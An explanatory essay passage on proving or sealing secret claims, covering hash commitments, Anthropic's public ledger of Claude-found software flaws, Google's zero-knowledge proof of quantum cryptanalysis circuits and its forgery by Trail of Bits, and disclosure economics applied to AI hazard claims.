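A speaker can also fix the text of a secret now and let others check it later. In 1610, Galileo sent Johannes Kepler 37 scrambled letters that stood for a Latin sentence saying he had observed the highest planet, Saturn, to be triple. If someone else had announced the discovery first, Galileo could have unscrambled the letters to show that he already knew. Robert Hooke did the same in 1676 with "ceiiinosssttuv." Two years later, he explained that it meant *ut tensio, sic vis* (as the extension, so the force), his law of springs.

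Anagrams are a weak way to commit to a secret claim. Hooke's fourteen letters have about 1.2 billion arrangements, which a computer can search quickly. An anagram can also have more than one solution. Kepler rearranged Galileo's letters into a line of rough Latin about two moons of Mars, and a less honest author than Galileo could have waited for someone to make a discovery and then chosen the solution that matched it. Even a genuine solution can be wrong. Galileo's described Saturn as triple, but he had seen its rings.

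The modern version is a *hash commitment*. A hash function turns any file into a number of fixed length, and changing one letter of the file changes the number unpredictably. The author publishes the number and keeps the file secret. Later she releases the file, and anyone can run the same function on it to see whether the numbers match.

A good commitment is *hiding*, which protects the author because nobody can work out the file from the number, and *binding*, which protects readers because the author can't later produce a different file with the same number. When Carlini and colleagues published their first hashes of unfixed software flaws, they relied on the difficulty of finding a file that matches a given number. Binding requires more, because a dishonest author could prepare two matching files before publishing anything. The function they used, a version of SHA-3, is designed to make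 that infeasible too.

Hiding can fail if the text is easy to guess. Suppose a researcher seals a sentence that names one of 10,000 programs and one of 50 kinds of flaw. There are only 500,000 such sentences, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. The remedy is a *salt*, a long random number that the author adds to the text before hashing it:

published number = H(salt, text)

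With a salt of 128 random bits, an attacker would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for each sentence they guessed. The author releases the salt with the text.

#### What a seal leaves open

Like Szilard's postmark, a commitment proves that a text existed by a certain time, but not that the text is true. For a commitment, that time is when somebody else saw the hash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their hidden files "could be empty." Someone with no discovery can hash a page of nonsense as easily as someone else can hash a real discovery, so the hash alone can't show which person has the discovery.

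A seal is stronger evidence when the speaker firmly promises to publish the text by a certain date. The promise makes exposure much more likely, and even a modest chance of exposure can deter a bluffer. This suits software flaws, which usually become much less dangerous once people install a fix. A recipe for a pathogen or a route to AGI has no date by which it becomes much less dangerous, and a seal that is never opened adds almost nothing to the speaker's claim.

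A cheat can also seal many guesses and reveal only the correct ones. If each guess has a 3% chance of coming true, a person who seals 50 has a 78% chance of at least one success, and she can present that success as the only guess she ever sealed. Readers need to know how many hashes she published in total, including any published elsewhere under another name.

#### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic now publishes its hashes in a public ledger of software flaws that its Claude models have found and that it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries as of November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). An entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic tells the program's maintainers about the flaw, and then it also shows the flaw's severity. The program's name appears only when the period for fixing the flaw ends.

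| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without the firms' review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 94.2% figure partly answers Schneier and Lie's question about false reports. But the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes severe ones, so the rate among the other 31,590 could be quite different. Anthropic pays the firms, and it counts a finding as valid even if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. It warns that the 3,225 findings it reported without review may include false ones.

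The number of patches is harder to inflate because maintainers decide for themselves whether a flaw is worth fixing. By that measure, outsiders had confirmed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The figure will probably rise, since patches take time.

The dashboard also compares the severity ratings that Claude and the outside firms gave to 1,868 findings. The ratings matched for 88% of them, but the firms agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical. The second figure matters more for judging how much danger the findings pose.

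The ledger makes it hard to seal many guesses and show only the hits, because Anthropic says it never removes a hash. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), if the company withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, the hash and date stay on the list, struck through and marked as withdrawn. If it withdraws the entry afterward, the entry also keeps its identifier and shows the date and reason. Readers can therefore count the withdrawals but can't always tell what they mean. Anthropic may have retracted a false finding, learned that the flaw was already known, or only edited the description, which produces a new hash and a new entry.

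Anthropic also lowered three of its totals between October and November, after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates and withdrawing some others. A company that cared only about impressive numbers would have been tempted to leave the totals uncorrected.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To establish when a hash existed, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved, much as physicists relied on the *Physical Review* to record when their wartime papers arrived. Anthropic doesn't mention a separate salt in its description of the sealed files, but each file includes a detailed account of the flaw and a hash of the code that demonstrates it, so its full contents would be very hard to guess.

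About three weeks after the ledger opened, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked whether Anthropic was keeping its promises. His *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that ten entries were still sealed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline and that 168 more would reach it within a month. He also thought that Anthropic's disclosure policy contradicted itself about when to publish details. He noticed that some patches seemed older than Anthropic's reports, so someone else may have found those flaws first. The ledger also lacked a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had described in April, although the November list includes it. Garrity could make these criticisms only because Anthropic had published the entries and deadlines.

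The ledger is good evidence that Claude finds many real flaws. It doesn't settle the dispute over whether Anthropic needed to withhold Mythos Preview, partly because the totals combine the findings of several models.

### Proving a result without showing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a secret has a particular property without revealing the secret. The security company Trail of Bits gives an example in its blog post *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A program takes two private numbers, adds them and publishes the total. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can produce a short certificate that the program ran correctly and gave 5. Anyone can check the certificate, but it doesn't reveal whether the private numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

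Google used the same kind of software in March 2026 to support a claim about breaking cryptography. Bitcoin and many other systems use elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a public key is easy to compute from a private key, but computing the private key from the public key is practically impossible on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built such a machine, so defenders want to know how large it would have to be. The required size depends on the circuit, the sequence of elementary operations the machine would carry out.

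Google's researchers had designed circuits that needed far fewer resources than any published. They normally published such designs in full, but this time they released only the resource estimate, because they thought the details might help attackers before cryptocurrencies could switch to safer cryptography. They also worried about making the claim without evidence. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, point out that a currency depends on public confidence, so an unsupported estimate could itself be an attack on it. Someone without such circuits could make the same announcement to frighten investors.

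#### What Google proved

The proof concerns point addition, a calculation that Shor's algorithm repeats many times and that accounts for most of its cost. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, proved that they had two circuits for it, within these limits:

| | Circuit that saves qubits | Circuit that saves gates |
|---|---|---|
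| Logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) | At most 1,175 | At most 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates (the most expensive operations) | At most 2.7 million | At most 2.1 million |
| All operations | At most 17 million | At most 17 million |
| Correct answers on test inputs | 9,024 of 9,024 | 9,024 of 9,024 |

The secret circuit replaces the private numbers in the adding example. A public program computes the circuit's hash, runs the circuit on 9,024 test inputs, counts its operations, and stops with an error if an answer is wrong or the circuit exceeds a limit. The certificate shows that the program finished without an error.

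Google's team could have cheated by choosing inputs on which a bad circuit happened to work. To prevent this, the program derives the inputs from the circuit itself, so changing the circuit changes the test. If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing would be at most

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

or less than 1 in 10³⁹. If an independent referee chose the inputs, 459 tests would be enough to catch such a circuit 99% of the time. The team needed many more because it could have tried one bad circuit after another in private until one passed, which is the same trick as sealing many guesses. At these odds, no amount of trying would help. A circuit that is right 99% of the time is good enough, since Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors.

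The other figures in the paper lie outside the proof. To get the cost of the whole attack, the researchers add 3 × 2¹⁶ gates to each point addition for looking up stored values, and multiply by the 28 additions that the algorithm needs. For the second circuit, this gives

28 × (2,100,000 + 196,608) ≈ 64 million

which they round up to 70 million. Specialists can check this step because it uses published methods.

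The researchers estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key in about nine minutes, roughly the time Bitcoin takes to record a transaction. These headline figures depend on further assumptions: a certain error rate, a particular way of connecting the qubits, a control system that reacts in 10 microseconds, and a machine that has done half the work in advance. The proof also can't show when anyone will build such a machine or whether withholding the circuits was wise. A reader who saw "proof" and "nine minutes" in the same news story could easily think Google had proved more than it did.

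A proof also reveals a little about the secret. Google's paper lists some techniques that readers could infer from it, though other researchers already used them. The paper also notes that its certificate relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind it warns about could forge it.

#### A false proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits forged a proof without a quantum computer. It published a certificate for a circuit that supposedly needed 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, and Google's checking software accepted it. No such circuit existed. The company had exploited programming errors in the software that Google used to test circuits. Google has since fixed the errors, and Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims are unaffected.

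The forgery shows that the figure of 1 in 10³⁹ overstated the strength of the evidence, because that figure assumes the software works as intended. Suppose there was a 1% chance that a cheat would have found and used a flaw in the software. The proof's likelihood ratio would then be about 100, which would raise a 5% prior to 84%. This would still be strong evidence, but the remaining doubt would be about programming, not quantum physics. Trail of Bits writes that such systems "redistribute" trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

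Trail of Bits found the errors because Google had published its testing software with clear instructions. If a company had kept the software private too, it would have left its errors for someone less honest to find.

#### The secret lasts two months

In early June, the French researcher Schrottenloher (2026) published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, whose circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's figures and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Google had published only upper limits, so its circuits may be somewhat better than the comparison suggests. Schrottenloher released his code and tested his circuits on 10,000 random inputs. His work made Google's claim much easier to believe and gave everyone the kind of design that Google had withheld.

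Craig Gidney, who found the improvement at Google, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In his blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney admits that the team never expected the secret to last the year. Multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of point addition, and four months before the proof the team had published a better way to multiply in a paper on another subject. Gidney says Schrottenloher worked out the improvement from the team's earlier papers. To keep it secret, the team would also have had to withhold its other results that used the same technique.

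He now thinks that the experiment had negligible benefits, and gives three reasons why such proofs will fail to protect secrets:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem.
- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to help someone find it.
- A proof tells violent people whom to threaten for the details.

He concludes, "We should just publish openly." His first two reasons apply to any believable hazard claim, and proof strengthens them because rivals no longer have to wonder whether the speaker is bluffing.

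Later events support his point about attention. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to shrink the same kind of circuit. In September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) reported a circuit with 49 fewer qubits than the limit for Google's gate-saving design, and about 45% less work by the paper's own measure. According to the paper, the comparison doesn't establish a speedup, because the circuits meet different standards of correctness. Still, the public designs were competitive with the secret ones within six months of the proof.

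The proof was probably most useful in the two months before Schrottenloher's paper, when it gave cryptocurrency developers a reason to believe a surprising number. Even then, many specialists might have believed Google without it, because the same team had a record of open and accurate work on quantum attacks. A stranger with the same circuit would have gained far more from a proof, because nobody would have had another reason to believe the claim.

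### When a speaker could prove it and doesn't

Such methods also affect people who don't use them. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's "The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality" and Paul Milgrom's "Good News and Bad News," explain why buyers should distrust a seller who could cheaply prove that his product is good but doesn't.

Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and can prove it for free. If nobody proved anything, buyers would pay the average, 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 would do better by proving their quality. The average of the silent sellers would then fall to 0.25, so those above 0.25 would prove theirs too, and so on until only the very worst stayed silent. If proof costs 0.1, only sellers above 0.2 prove their quality, and buyers pay the silent ones 0.1.

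The same reasoning applies to hazard claims. As proofs become easier to produce, more people who have dangerous knowledge will use them, so a growing share of those who still say only "I know something dangerous" will be pretending.

In "Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information" (1985), Ronald Dye gave a reason why the process may not go so far. In his model, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove that he has none, so investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or knows nothing. If managers have information half the time, those who know their firm is worth more than about 0.41 on the same scale disclose it. The others stay silent, and investors value every silent firm at about 0.41.

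A holder whose secret can't be proved gets similar cover. In the group of a hundred researchers, for example, four holders, twenty-eight sincerely mistaken people and ten bluffers claimed to have a dangerous secret. Suppose some of the holders can prove theirs and do so, while the other claimants carry on as before.

| Holders who prove their secret | Holders among those who only claim | Listener's belief in a bare claim |
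|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 42 | 9.5% |
| One of four | 3 of 41 | 7.3% |
| Two of four | 2 of 40 | 5.0% |
| Three of four | 1 of 39 | 2.6% |
| All four | 0 of 38 | 0% |

Once half the holders prove their secrets, a bare claim leaves the listener's belief at the 5% she started with, and if more than half do, a bare claim lowers it. Belief would fall more slowly if some mistaken researchers discovered their error while trying to construct a proof. If half of the twenty-eight mistaken researchers dropped their claims for this reason and two holders proved theirs, the two remaining holders would be among 26 researchers making bare claims, and belief would be 7.7%.

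A listener should therefore ask whether the particular speaker could have provided proof. Gidney's objections are good reasons for a sincere holder not to publish a certificate, but most of them don't apply to a confidential briefing. Someone who refuses to brief a competent, discreet critic has less of an excuse than someone who only declines to publish a certificate.

### Which AI secrets could be sealed

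Google could write a program to test its secret circuits because point addition has a right answer. The program tested only whether the circuits were correct and how large they were. The evidence that such circuits are dangerous came from decades of public research on what a quantum computer could do with them. An AI hazard claim would need both a test that a machine or a neutral person could run and an accepted reason to think anything passing the test is dangerous.

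Some claims meet both conditions. If OpenAI or Anthropic had the fast factoring algorithm that Scott Aaronson had heard rumors about, the company wouldn't need a zero-knowledge proof. It could publish the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from an old public challenge that nobody is known to have factored, and anyone could check them by multiplying. Publishing them would also reveal that RSA was broken, so a careful company might prefer to show them only to a government agency.

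A way to train AI systems with less computation is harder to certify. In principle, a program could check that a secret method produced a model with a certain score while using less than a certain amount of computation. But software of the kind Google used has to prove every step, and even a small training run of 10¹⁸ operations would take hundreds of millions of times as many steps as the billions in Google's run. A neutral laboratory could instead run the secret code on its own machines, within an agreed limit on computation, and report the score. This is closer to Kaminsky's phone call than to Google's certificate, because the laboratory might leak the method or misjudge it. A good score from a small run also wouldn't show that the method works at a larger scale.

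Arguments are even harder to check. Many of the secrets that AI safety researchers describe are reasons to expect AGI soon, or reasons why some plan for controlling it will fail. No program can run such an argument on 9,024 test inputs and count the errors. A hash can show that the author had written the argument down by a certain date, which would at least rule out a bluffer who had nothing in mind. People would still have to judge whether the argument is sound, and competent judges disagree even about public arguments. Kaminsky's critics could be certain he was right after a phone call, but someone who heard Yudkowsky's argument in confidence might say only that it was interesting and had raised her estimate from 10% to 20%.
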